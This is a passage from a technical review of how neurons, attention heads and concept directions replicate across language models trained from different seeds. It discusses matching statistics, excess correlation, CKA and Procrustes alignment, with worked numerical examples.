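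Soft matching avoids a flaw in best-partner scores, which favour large layers. Khosla and Williams give an example with two three-unit networks that have nothing in common with each other, and a six-unit network that contains copies of all their units. Every unit in the small networks has a perfect partner in the large one, so each small network gets a best-partner score of 1 against the large network, while the two small networks score 0 against each other. These scores would imply that two unrelated networks are both identical to the third. A soft matching score based on correlations instead gives each small network a similarity of 0.5 to the large one, because half of the large network's units have to be matched with units unlike themselves.

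For two layers of equal size, soft matching reduces to one-to-one matching, apart from a constant factor. So it adds nothing for ordinary replicates, and it still has to match units that have no counterpart. It also summarises a whole layer in one number, which gives very little information about the medical neuron.

### Why a high correlation can be luck

Every matching method returns a best match, even for a unit that has no counterpart. Measured on n independent inputs, the correlation between two unrelated units varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. For 100 inputs this is 0.1, so a correlation of 0.4 between two units chosen in advance would be remarkable. But best-partner matching takes the highest of 98,304 correlations, and the highest of that many random values usually lies a little more than four standard deviations above the mean. A unit with no counterpart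 would therefore correlate with its best partner at about 0.4 when measured on 100 inputs and about 0.14 on 1,000.

Restricting the search to one layer of 4,096 units lowers the second figure only to just over 0.11. Using ten times as many inputs helps much more, reducing the chance level to about a third.

These figures assume that inputs are independent and that activations roughly follow a bell curve, but real activations often violate both assumptions. A thousand tokens from ten medical abstracts are in some ways closer to ten independent inputs than to a thousand. Rare extreme values can also dominate the correlation. If two unrelated units both jump to 50 on the first token of every text and stay near zero otherwise, their correlation will be close to 1 however many texts the sample includes.

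### Fresh inputs and untrained networks

The easiest way to guard against chance matches is to choose each unit's partner on one set of documents and recompute the correlation on another. The new value is no longer the highest of many, so a correlation of 0.4 that arose by chance falls to around zero, give or take 0.1 with 100 new inputs. The data should be split by document, not by token, so that no document contributes to both sets.

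Fresh inputs can also show whether the partner represents the right concept. Suppose the medical neuron is fully on for 2% of tokens, all medical, and off for the rest. A unit in another run is fully on for the same tokens and for another 2% from physics and chemistry papers, and off otherwise. The correlation between the two is still 0.70, though half of the tokens that activate the second unit aren't medical. The test set should therefore include plenty of scientific text from other fields, and the researcher should repeat the original localisation procedure on the partner instead of relying on the correlation.

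But a similarity can be real and hold on fresh inputs without coming from learning. For example, the two units whose activations jump on the first token would still match on fresh inputs. Two networks with the same architecture may also respond somewhat alike before any training, because they process the same input in the same way. A researcher can measure this by matching the units of two untrained networks.

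Wang and colleagues found some similarity between untrained networks, which they attribute to initial weights drawn from the same distribution. With mutual matching, Dravid and colleagues found few pairs in untrained networks, and the number didn't rise systematically with model size as it did in trained ones. The rise also disappeared in trained models when they broke the correspondence between the inputs. The similarity to expect without learning thus seems to depend on the method, so each study needs its own control.

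### The rotated baseline and excess correlation

In a trained layer, many units may respond a little to medical text, and the medical neuron may correlate with one of them for that reason alone. Comparison with an untrained network doesn't control for this, because an untrained network lacks the general information that a layer gains in training. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared each unit with random mixtures of a trained layer's units.

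Multiplying the second run's layer activations by a random matrix approximately rotates them, producing mixtures of the original units. The mixtures draw on the same information as the units, but none of them has a special role. If the first run's medical neuron correlates as strongly with its best mixture as with its best unit, the second run has no unit that specialises in the way the medical neuron does. If it correlates far more strongly with its best unit, individual units matter.

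The excess correlation of unit i in the anchor run a puts this into one number:

ϱᵢ = (1/|M|) Σₘ ( maxⱼ ρᵢⱼ − maxⱼ ρ̄ᵢⱼ ).

M is the set of other replicates, and |M|, their number, is four here. For each replicate m, the first maximum is the unit's highest correlation with any real unit in m. The second, marked by the bar over ρ, is its highest correlation with any of the random mixtures. The formula subtracts the second from the first and averages the differences over the replicates.

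Suppose the medical neuron's best correlations in the four other runs are 0.80, 0.75, 0.78 and 0.71, and its best correlations with mixtures are 0.20, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.20. The differences are 0.60, 0.53, 0.60 and 0.51, and their average, 0.56, is the neuron's excess correlation. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5. This one would qualify, though they say that no principled threshold exists.

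The average can hide a missing counterpart. Best correlations of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.30, each with a baseline of 0.20, give an excess of 0.55, which also passes the threshold even though the fourth run has nothing like the medical neuron. This may not happen often, because Gurnee and colleagues found that the highest and lowest of a universal neuron's four best correlations differed by only 0.105 on average. Still, a researcher interested in one concept should report every run separately. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), applies the 0.5 threshold to each run separately, which gives four sets of universal neurons instead of one.

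A high baseline can also hide a good match. If a signal is present throughout a layer, random mixtures will also correlate with it. A unit with a best correlation of 0.95 and a baseline of 0.50 has an excess of only 0.45 and fails the threshold. Reporting the correlation and the baseline along with their difference would reveal such cases.

Reporting both terms also matters when comparing models of different sizes. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, criticise a similar correction for CKA, a score that measures how similarly two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another. Studies of CKA often take the highest score over all pairs of layers and then correct it with the scores that arise when the inputs are paired at random. Shi and colleagues show that the chance level of this maximum grows with the effective dimension of the activations (roughly, the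 number of independent ways in which they vary), so larger models may lose more to the correction. For the LLaMA-1 language models, the correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When the layer was fixed, at mid depth or at the end of the model, the trend kept its sign.

Shi and colleagues did not study excess correlation, so this is only an analogy. Gurnee and colleagues subtract a maximum taken over random mixtures of units, and this maximum might grow with model size, stay the same or shrink. This matters little for replicates of one model, whose baselines should be similar. However, if a large model has a lower average excess correlation than a small one, the reason may be a larger subtracted term rather than worse matches between units.

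### Why two early studies disagreed

Li and colleagues concluded that networks trained from different seeds share a core of features. Three years later, Wang and colleagues, including one of Li's co-authors, concluded that most convolutional layers (the layers that scan an image for local patterns) have very little in common across seeds.

Li and colleagues recorded activations over the whole ImageNet validation set. In every convolutional layer, the correlation between a unit and its best partner ranged from near 1 down to about 0.3, so some units had almost perfect counterparts and others had no close one. The share of units with no partner correlated above 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

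Wang and colleagues trained five networks for each of several deeper architectures, on ImageNet or the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset. They measured similarity as the share of a layer's units that belong to the largest match. This similarity was close to zero in most convolutional layers of the deep networks and higher near the input and output. They attribute the similarity near the input to the shared images and the simplicity of early filters. Near the output, they attribute it to accurate networks having to give similar answers. Even in these layers they found very few small matches, so almost no single unit had a counterpart.

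Part of the disagreement arises because one criterion is stricter than the other. For activations with a mean of zero, predicting a unit from one partner with correlation ρ leaves an error of √(1 − ρ²) times the length of the unit's activation vector. Li and colleagues used a correlation of 0.5 as a modest threshold, which leaves an error of 0.87. In the test of Wang and colleagues, a one-to-one match at ε = 0.5 requires a correlation of at least 0.87, and even a correlation of 0.95 leaves an error of 0.31. Many pairs that Li and colleagues would count as similar therefore fail this test at small values of ε.

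Matching groups of units could in principle make up for this, since several units together can predict another better than one can. But every unit in a match must be predictable enough from units that remain in the match. When the algorithm removes one unit, others that relied on it may fail in the next round, and removing those may cause more to fail. The largest match in a layer can therefore shrink to almost nothing even though most units are partly predictable.

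The two groups' measurements also conflict less than their conclusions do. Li and colleagues' evidence for shared features is strongest in the first two layers, and 92% of the units in their fourth layer had no reasonable partner. Wang and colleagues studied networks with many more layers, most of them far from the input. They asked whether their result meant that the networks had learned different representations or that their measure was poor.

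Unlike those two studies, Khosla and Williams compared real units with rotated ones, using small image classifiers trained from different seeds. They rotated one network's activations step by step, from the original units to random mixtures of them, and recomputed the soft matching score at each step. In both an early and a late layer, the score fell gradually as the rotation increased. Units in different runs are therefore more alike than expected by chance, even if few have an exact counterpart.

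## How often do the same neurons and attention heads recur?

Few neurons in a language model have close counterparts in models trained from other seeds. Gurnee and colleagues compared the neurons in one of the five Stanford GPT-2 medium models with those in the other four, using 100 million tokens of text. They counted a neuron as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. Excess correlation is the neuron's highest correlation with a real neuron minus its highest correlation with a random mixture of neurons.

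Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.27%) passed, though the paper's text gives the share as 1.23%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

One proposed explanation for the difference is that universal neurons become rarer as models grow. But Pythia-160M has as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 small, so size can't be the whole explanation. Training data can't be either, because the two GPT-2 models were trained on the same data. GPT-2 small does have more neurons whose weights closely resemble those of another neuron in the same model, and this redundancy can raise the share of universal neurons even if the runs have no more concepts in common. For example, if five neurons in the anchor run do the same job, and each of the other runs has at least one neuron that does it, all five count as universal.

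The share also depends on the chosen threshold. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* reports that, three quarters of the way through training GPT-2 small, 11.33% of neurons passed at a threshold of 0.4, 5.71% at 0.5 and 2.41% at 0.6, so a shift of 0.1 roughly doubles or halves the share. The figure at 0.5 also differs from the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found earlier in the same family of models. The later study used only 5 million tokens and unfinished models, and it applied the threshold to each pair of runs separately. It's safer to say that a small minority of neurons have close counterparts than to quote any one percentage.

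That minority is fairly stable during training. In the same study, 4.74% of neurons were universal at 100,000 steps, and more than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at a later checkpoint. In the last two layers, more than 90% remained universal, while neurons in layers 3 to 5 (of 12, counting from zero) stopped being universal more often.

### What the recurring neurons have in common

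The input to a universal neuron is usually negative, which keeps the neuron off, but occasionally it jumps to a large positive value, as one would expect if the neuron detects a single thing. The inputs of other neurons mostly follow a rough bell curve. Universal neurons also tend to have large weights. Training used weight decay, which shrinks weights that don't help the model's predictions, so large weights suggest that a neuron matters. Weight size is only a rough guide, though, because most of the neurons with the very largest weights respond to the marker at the start of the text.

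The measure may be biased towards detectors of this kind. A random mixture of 4,096 neurons will rarely reproduce one neuron's occasional spikes, so the subtraction removes less of a spiky neuron's correlation than it does for a neuron whose signal is present throughout the layer. This could explain some of the difference between universal neurons and the rest.

To find out what universal neurons respond to, Gurnee and colleagues inspected many by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test takes a label, such as "this token contains a digit", and computes how much of the variation in the neuron's activation the label explains:

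1 − [(1 − β)σ₀² + βσ₁²] / σ²

Here β is the share of tokens that have the label, σ₀² is the variance of the activation on tokens without the label, σ₁² is the variance on tokens with it, and σ² is the variance over all tokens. Suppose 2% of tokens have the label, and the neuron's activation averages 5 on those tokens and 0 elsewhere, with a variance of 0.1 in both groups. The overall variance is 0.59, and the label explains 83% of it.

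The tests and the inspection by hand produced a small number of families:

| Family | Active when | Where it is most common |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | The current token is a particular word or part of a word | First two layers |
| Previous-token | The token before has some property, such as containing a comma | Layers 4–6 |
| Position | The token stands at certain places in the text, whatever it is | Layers 0–2 |
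| Syntax | The token is, for example, a negation, a plural or a certain verb form | No particular depth |
| Semantic | The text is about a certain topic or of a certain kind | No depth given |

Unigram neurons were the most common type. They include "alphabet" neurons, which respond to a single letter and more weakly to tokens that begin with it. Of the 26 letters, 18 had at least one such neuron. The medical neuron belongs to the semantic family, along with neurons for places in Canada, Japan or Latin America. Topics are harder to label automatically than commas, so this family is probably larger than the tests suggest.

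The medical neuron is one of the few that recur. Many of the 1,253 universal neurons in GPT-2 medium are near-duplicates of each other, and 105 of them respond to the marker at the start of the text, so together they represent fewer than 1,253 shared concepts. Few of the duplicates have the same weights, which fits the idea that they respond alike to common inputs but differently to rarer ones.

A neuron's best match in another run usually sits at a similar depth. The quality of the match also varies little from run to run. For each neuron in the anchor run, the highest and lowest of its best correlations in the four other runs differed by only 0.049 on average. So a neuron without a good match in one run will probably lack one in the others too.

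Some regularities can be found across runs without matching individual neurons. Gurnee and colleagues looked only at neurons' outgoing weights in five runs of GPT-2 medium and found the same pattern at nearly the same depths in each. In the second half of the model, neurons that raise the probability of a related set of tokens (years, for example) become increasingly common. At the very end, neurons that lower the probability of such a set suddenly outnumber them. A kind of neuron can therefore appear consistently across runs even if most neurons of that kind have no close counterpart in other runs.

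The study classified only universal neurons, so it doesn't show that they are easier to interpret than other neurons. The matching experiments were also limited to models with at most about 400 million parameters. The study concludes that single neurons are the wrong unit of analysis for most of what a network does.

### How Bali and colleagues score attention heads

An attention head is much larger than a neuron, and GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons but only 144 heads. Researchers often describe circuits in language models in terms of heads. Bali and colleagues tested whether the same heads form in every run.

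They trained 26 configurations. Twenty-four are small models that vary in number of layers (2, 4 or 8), heads per layer (8 or 16), training algorithm (Adam or AdamW), and whether they have feed-forward layers. They trained each of these from 50 seeds on 2 billion tokens of web text. The other two configurations are GPT-2 small with each algorithm, trained from five seeds each on 9 billion tokens. The total is 1,210 models, far more than any of the public suites contain, but most are tiny.

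For each token in a text, a head distributes a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it. These weights form a table with a row and a column for every token. If two runs read the same prompt, the rows and columns of their tables stand for the same tokens, so the tables are directly comparable. The only unknown is which head in one run belongs with which head in the other. The stability score settles this in four steps:

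1. For one prompt, compute the cosine similarity between the table of a head in the anchor run and the table of a head in the same layer of another run. The result is 1 if the tables are identical and 0 if they put no weight in the same places.
2. Average this similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Repeat the first two steps for every head in that layer of the other run, and keep the highest average.
4. Average these highest values over all the other runs.

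In symbols, the stability of head h is

S(h) = 1/(N − 1) · Σₙ maxⱼ [ 1/|P| · Σₚ cos(Aₕ(p), Aⱼ(p)) ],

where N is the number of runs, n goes through every run but the anchor, j goes through the heads in the same layer of run n, P is the set of prompts, and A(p) is a head's table for prompt p. This is best-partner matching, so two heads in the anchor run can share a partner.

The score measures only where a head attends, so two heads with identical tables would count as a perfect match even if they copied different information from the tokens they attend to.

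### The dip in the middle layers

In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Stability rose again in the last layers. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models.

Bali and colleagues tested whether the same heads form in every run but at slightly different depths. They allowed a head to match any head in the other run, whatever its layer. Scores rose only slightly, and the dip remained. Most heads still found their best match at the same depth, though those in the middle layers matched heads in neighbouring layers more often.

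The dip may partly reflect how easily heads match by chance, because the score has no equivalent of the rotated baseline. If all eight heads in a layer put nearly all their weight on the first token, each would have an almost perfect match in another run, even though none had a counterpart of its own. Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers resemble the other heads in their layer, while those in the middle layers are the most distinctive. Distinctive heads are harder to match by chance, so they would score lower even if true counterparts were equally common at every depth. Comparing each head's best match with its similarity to the other heads in its layer would help separate these explanations.

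Stability also fell sharply when they lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 words, which they suggest is because longer prompts allow more variation in how tokens interact. Some of the fall may come from the way cosine similarity depends on prompt length, though. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row of the attention matrix is the same for every head. A head that always attends to the first token and a head that always attends to the current one agree only in that row, which gives a cosine similarity of 1/n for a prompt of n tokens, or 0.2 for five tokens and 0.02 for fifty. Still, the 100 prompts in the main experiments had only about 15 to 80 tokens, so the scores may well be lower on texts of ordinary length.

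### What AdamW changes

Layers in which the query weights (one of the sets of weights that determine where a head attends) were larger tended to be less stable. The correlation between the size of these weights and stability was −0.51 and −0.82 in the two versions of GPT-2 small, and ranged from −0.03 to −0.84 in the eight-layer models. (The values of exactly −1 or 1 for two-layer models mean nothing, because a line through two points always fits.)

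This led Bali and colleagues to try AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks all the weights a little at every step. It made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without feed-forward layers, and it hardly changed how well the models predicted text. Shallow models with feed-forward layers gained little. This matters for choosing replicates, because two training methods with nearly the same performance can differ in how well their models' internal parts match across seeds. The figure of 0.70 comes from plain Adam, so it may understate stability in models trained with weight decay, such as the Stanford GPT-2 models.

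### Is the residual stream more stable than the heads?

The replicates made similar predictions although their attention heads differed, so Bali and colleagues also compared the residual stream just after each attention layer. The residual stream was consistently more stable than the heads under both training algorithms.

But the residual stream was scored with CKA, which compares how two runs arrange the same inputs and ignores rotations. Two residual streams can therefore get a perfect score even if none of their coordinates match. The heads were matched one at a time, so if two runs contain the same information but divide it differently among their heads, the score for the heads falls and the score for the residual stream doesn't. A CKA of 0.9 and a cosine similarity of 0.7 also aren't on a common scale, so the difference between them has no clear meaning.

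Bali and colleagues warn that CKA can underestimate similarity, but it can also overestimate it. Their version converts the distances between prompts into similarities. If all prompts are about equally far apart in both runs, the score will be close to 1 even when the prompts are paired wrongly. Shuffling one run's prompts and recomputing the score would show whether this happened. A fairer test would also apply CKA to both the combined output of a layer's heads and the residual stream. The residual stream may be more stable, but the paper's comparison can't establish that.

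### Do unstable heads matter more?

The unstable heads do not appear to be the unimportant ones. Bali and colleagues removed each head of the anchor run in turn, measured how much the model's predictions got worse, and correlated this damage with stability within each layer. The correlations were small and noisy, but they tended to become more negative with depth, so in later layers removing the less stable heads did somewhat more damage.

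With eight heads in a layer, the correlation between two unrelated quantities varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.38, so a small correlation in one model is almost no evidence of a relationship. Bali and colleagues claim in their abstract that unstable heads in deeper layers become more important than others in the same layer. Their plain-language summary for the ICML 2026 conference limits the claim to some deeper layers, which fits the data better. Still, the results give no reason to dismiss unstable heads as unimportant.

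### Native axes and rotated axes

CKA gives the same result for every rotation of the residual stream, so it can't show whether individual coordinates mean anything. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing Pythia-160M with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different seed, and with eleven models from other training efforts, including GPT-2, LLaMA and Mamba models.

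They ran every model on the same 627 sentences and averaged the residual-stream activations over the tokens of each sentence. They left out the first token and some final ones because their very large activations inflated the results. Using 60% of the sentences, they matched each coordinate of one model with the most strongly correlated coordinate of the other, then measured the correlation of these pairs on held-out sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating one model's activations. A rotation preserves all distances between sentences, so if the original (native) axes are arbitrary, it should not affect the correlations.

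Across the twelve pairs, the correlation averaged 0.27 with the native axes and 0.25 with rotated ones, an average gap of 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). The two Pythia-160M replicates had the highest correlation of any pair, at 0.30, but their gap was about as large as the others'. So the replicates were more alike than models from different families, but most of this extra similarity remained after rotation. It seems to lie in how the models arrange sentences, not in the axes themselves.

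A gap of 0.021 is tiny, since a correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7% of a coordinate's variation and one of 0.25 for about 6%. The gap can still be reliable, because each value is an average over hundreds of coordinates, four layers and ten random rotations, which cancels out most of the noise. The gap also had the same sign in all twelve pairs. If native and rotated axes were equally good, either sign would be equally likely in each pair, and the probability of all twelve signs matching would be 2 × (1/2)¹² ≈ 0.0005, the p-value de Varda and colleagues report.

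That calculation treats the pairs as independent, but every pair includes the same Pythia-160M model. If that model were unusual, all twelve results would share the error. A second experiment used one pair of replicates at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, so no two pairs shared a model. At the end of training, the gap was between 0.009 and 0.017, averaging 0.014. In the untrained models it averaged 0.003, which is not distinguishable from zero. Most of the preference for certain axes therefore develops during training, and the largest increase came after about 30,000 of the 143,000 steps.

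For replicates, 0.014 is probably the better estimate, but it rests on one pair per size, so it doesn't show how much the gap varies between seeds. The experiment also shows that overall agreement can rise while agreement between axes falls. In the 160M and 410M models, a similarity measure that ignores rotation rose throughout training, while the match between coordinates peaked within roughly the first 2,000 steps, then fell and only partly recovered.

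### What "partially canonical" means

Random rotations give a lower limit for comparison. For an upper limit, de Varda and colleagues searched for the rotation that best matched one model's coordinates to the other's, again testing the result on fresh sentences. Native axes would do no better than random ones if they were arbitrary, and no rotation could improve on them if they were canonical, meaning that every model settled on the same set. They did slightly better than random axes and much worse than the best rotation, so de Varda and colleagues call them "partially canonical".

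De Varda and colleagues found the same order when they matched coordinates with brain scans of people reading the sentences, and with linguistic properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical. In one of the brain comparisons, the correlation was 0.037 with random axes, 0.044 with native axes and 0.057 with the best rotation, so the native axes achieved about a third of the best rotation's improvement over random axes. Between models, the native axes fell further short of the best rotation. In earlier work on image networks, the native axes came much closer to the best rotation. De Varda and colleagues suggest that language models may have to reuse the same coordinates for many kinds of information.

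The gap between native and random axes was close to 0.02 at each of the four depths tested. These results show no sign of the middle-layer dip that Bali and colleagues found in attention patterns, though such a dip need not appear in the coordinates of the residual stream.

### How few counterparts and non-arbitrary axes fit together

The studies compared different things, which partly explains how coordinates can matter even though almost 99% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium have no close counterpart. Gurnee and colleagues compared hidden neurons, which can't be rotated freely, while de Varda and colleagues compared coordinates of the residual stream, which in principle can be.

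The results are also numerically compatible. Gurnee and colleagues counted the neurons above a high threshold, while de Varda and colleagues averaged over all coordinates. In a layer with 1,000 coordinates, an average gap of 0.021 could come from 50 coordinates with gaps of 0.42 and 950 with none, or from all 1,000 with gaps of 0.021. No coordinate would pass a threshold of 0.5 in either case, yet the axes wouldn't be arbitrary. The first case would be consistent with the few extreme coordinates that Elhage and colleagues found in the residual stream, but the average can't show which case is closer to the truth.

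The scores for attention heads don't show that heads recur more reliably than neurons. Even in the worst layer of the eight-layer model, heads averaged 0.70, which looks much better than anything in the neuron studies. But Bali and colleagues subtracted no baseline, and attention weights are never negative, so unrelated heads can score well above zero.

A researcher who has traced a concept to an ordinary neuron will therefore probably not find a closely matching neuron in a model trained from another seed, especially if the original neuron is active on many different inputs. Failing to find a match is only weak evidence that the second model lacks the concept, because that model may represent it along a direction that doesn't correspond to any single neuron.

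## How are concepts compared when they are directions?

To find out whether a replicate represents medical text along some direction, a researcher can fit a new probe in every run and compare how well the probes work and in which layers. A researcher can also learn a map between the coordinates of two runs, use it to transfer the anchor run's direction to the other run, and test whether the direction still works there. A broader check compares how two whole layers arrange the same inputs, without picking out any direction.

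### Fitting the direction again in each run

The simplest direction for a concept is the mean difference, or contrast vector,

Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀,

where μ₁ is a layer's average activation on medical passages and μ₀ its average on other passages. It ignores how much the passages vary within each group, so the two groups' scores along it may overlap a lot. A discriminant direction corrects for this:

w ∝ (C + λI)⁻¹ Δμ.

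C is the covariance of the activations within the groups, I is the identity matrix, and λ controls the correction. A very large λ gives back the mean difference.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions along this range in three language models from different families. They measured detection by the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it (the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance). For truthfulness and sentiment, the best discriminants reached 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference reached 0.60 to 0.89. But the best truthfulness probe changed the models' answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did when both had equal side effects on unrelated text. Someone who uses a mean difference in the anchor run and a trained probe in the replicates could therefore mistake a change of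 method for an effect of the seed.

A researcher can compare the fitted vectors from different runs by the scores they give to the same new passages. Comparing the vectors number by number makes no sense, because the runs' coordinates differ. Two probes with 95% accuracy might still rank passages differently, for instance if one responds mostly to drug names and the other to the style of an abstract. It's best to correlate their scores separately for medical and non-medical passages. If each probe separates the two groups by four standard deviations, the difference between the groups alone produces a correlation of 0.8, even when the scores within each group are unrelated.

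Repeating the fit in every layer shows how deep in the model the concept becomes readable. The single best layer is a poor summary of that depth. Sadeghi and Becker chose one layer of each model in advance, about 44% of the way through, and its AUROC (averaged over three concepts) was within 0.004 of the best layer's in every model. If accuracy is that flat around its peak, noise could make layer 9 the best in one run and layer 14 the best in another. The earliest layer within, say, one point of the peak is more informative, and the whole curve across layers is more informative still.

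### Carrying a direction from one run to another

Refitting gives each replicate its own direction, and these directions may capture different things. A stricter test keeps the anchor run's direction and maps it into the replicate's coordinates. A rotation is the natural map because the residual stream can be rotated without changing what a model computes.

Let A hold the anchor run's activations, with one row per input, and let B hold the replicate's activations on the same inputs. Procrustes alignment subtracts each column's mean and then finds the matrix R that minimises

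‖AR − B‖ subject to RᵀR = I,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. (The condition also allows mirror images.) The solution, as given in *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), which uses the method to rotate a model's activations for one language towards those for English, takes two steps:

M = AᵀB = USVᵀ, then R = UVᵀ.

The factors U and V are orthogonal, and S is diagonal with no negative entries. The squared error expands to ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 tr(RᵀM), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. A rotation doesn't change the first two terms, so the best R maximizes tr(RᵀM), which equals tr(S·VᵀRᵀU). The matrix VᵀRᵀU is also orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1. The trace is therefore largest when that matrix is the identity, which means R = UVᵀ.

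Take a layer with only two coordinates and four inputs:

| Input | Anchor run | Replicate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

Here M has the rows (0, 8) and (−2, 0), and R is a quarter turn with the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Suppose inputs 1 and 3 are a medical and a non-medical passage, so the concept's direction in the anchor run is (1, 0). Multiplying by R turns it into (0, 1), which separates the same two passages in the replicate. Without the rotation, (1, 0) would give both passages a score of zero in the replicate.

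If the replicate had (−3, 0) and (3, 0) for inputs 2 and 4, the best rotation would be the same quarter turn, but it would miss both inputs by 2. A general linear map could fit them exactly by stretching one axis. Real replicates might differ by more than a rotation, but there is some evidence that rotations are enough. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes a 2021 result by Csiszárik and colleagues, in which Procrustes aligned the later layers of differently initialised image networks as accurately as a general linear map.

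If the map between two runs stretches some axes more than others, a probe and a steering direction need different translations. Suppose the replicate's coordinates match the anchor run's, except that the second is always ten times as large. The steering direction (1, 1) becomes (1, 10) in the replicate, because the second coordinate needs a push ten times as large. The probe (1, 1) becomes (1, 0.1), because the second coordinate of the activations is already ten times as large. The cosine similarity between these two translations is only 0.2. In general, a steering direction is multiplied by the map from the anchor run to the replicate, while a probe is multiplied by the transpose of the map from the replicate to the anchor run. For a rotation, the two rules give the same vector.

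Sadeghi and Becker used both rules to carry directions between their three models. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts without concept labels, so the maps could not learn truthfulness or sentiment from labels. A carried probe kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probe. A carried mean difference kept 44–93% of the steering effect of the receiving model's own, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of 12 cases. Part of this gap may come from the measure, since AUROC scores near the maximum can differ only slightly. On a scale without that ceiling, the probes kept 65–79%, which was still the larger share in nine of the 12 cases. The maps also fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, which could have weakened the steering.

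*Atlas-Alignment* (2025) also finds that rotations can transfer much of a steering vector's effect from one language model to another. It reports that Procrustes rotation did better than the other maps it tried, including linear regression. The translated vectors scored on average 5.6 points lower on steering success than the receiving model's own vectors.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits the rotation on one set of concepts and tests it by steering with other concepts, whose words share no stems with the first set. It compares each carried vector with the receiving model's own vector, a random direction, and a vector carried by a rotation fitted on wrongly paired concepts. A carried vector that steers no better than the last two gives no evidence of a shared concept.

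These studies compare different models, not replicates of the same model. A new seed is a smaller change than a new model, so directions probably carry over at least as well between replicates, but these experiments don't test that.

### How a flexible map can create agreement

A linear map between two layers of 512 coordinates has 512² = 262,144 free coefficients. Like a weighted sum of many units, it can usually fit 500 inputs perfectly, even if they are paired at random.

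A rotation has about half as many degrees of freedom as a general linear map and can't stretch, so it is less likely to make unrelated representations appear to match. It can still mislead when there are few inputs. Fifty random vectors of equal length in 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a rotation can line up two such sets fairly well whichever vectors are paired. Fitting the rotation on thousands of inputs and testing it on new ones mostly avoids this problem.

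If the map is a neural network, it might compute the concept itself, and testing on fresh inputs would not reveal this. For example, the map might use the words in a passage to classify it as medical, then encode the result in the other run's coordinates. A probe would then find the concept there, even on new passages. It therefore makes sense to start with a rotation and to count any improvement from a more flexible map separately.

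A map between two models can have a lower error but be worse at matching their activations. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares maps between language models trained separately on different languages. The average squared error was 2.258 without a map, 0.689 with a rotation, 0.439 with an affine map (a linear map plus an offset) and 0.456 with a small neural network. But the rotation was best at identifying which activation in the other model belonged to the same text, succeeding in 88.7% of cases, compared with 0.2% without a map. The paper's explanation is that a rotation preserves all the angles between activations, whereas the other maps distort them to reduce the error.

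### Comparing the geometry of a whole layer

Comparing the distances between inputs avoids the need to fit a map. In the example with four inputs, the distance between inputs 1 and 2 is √5 in both runs, and the distance between inputs 1 and 3 is 4 in both. The other distances also match, because a rotation can't change them.

In representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, a researcher takes each network and computes the distance between its representations of every pair of inputs. The table of these distances is called the representational dissimilarity matrix. The similarity of two networks is the correlation between their tables. The correlation is lower when one network represents two inputs similarly and the other represents them differently.

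Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products instead of distances. If K and L are the tables of dot products between centred activations in the two runs, then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²),

where i and j go through all the inputs. This is the cosine similarity between the two tables. It equals 1 if the activations differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale.

The chance level of CKA grows with the effective dimension of the activations. Shi and colleagues put it at √(Pₐ·P_b)/(m − 1) for m inputs, where Pₐ and P_b are the effective dimensions of the two layers. For two layers whose activations vary equally in 50 directions, the chance level is about 0.51 with 100 inputs and 0.05 with 1,000.

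A high CKA, even one that isn't due to chance, is little evidence that any one concept has replicated. If an anchor run's activations vary equally in 100 directions, one of them the medical direction, and a replicate is identical except that it lacks that direction, the CKA between them is √0.99, or about 0.995. Most researchers would call these layers the same, although one of them is missing the concept under study. Losing a concept that accounts for less of the variation than the average direction would lower the CKA even less.

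The reverse also happens when a replicate keeps the medical direction but rearranges most of the others. CKA will then be low, but a probe will still work well. Whole-layer scores such as CKA are useful as background, for example to see at which depth replicates start to diverge, but a claim about a particular concept has to be based on a probe or a carried direction.

### Why ten networks diverged and a hundred converged

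The main early study of how a layer's geometry varies with the seed came from neuroscience, where researchers often compare a single trained network with the brain. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten networks for each of two architectures on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten categories. Within each set of ten, the networks saw the images in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. The networks reached similar accuracies, between 84.4% and 85.9% for the All-CNN-C architecture.

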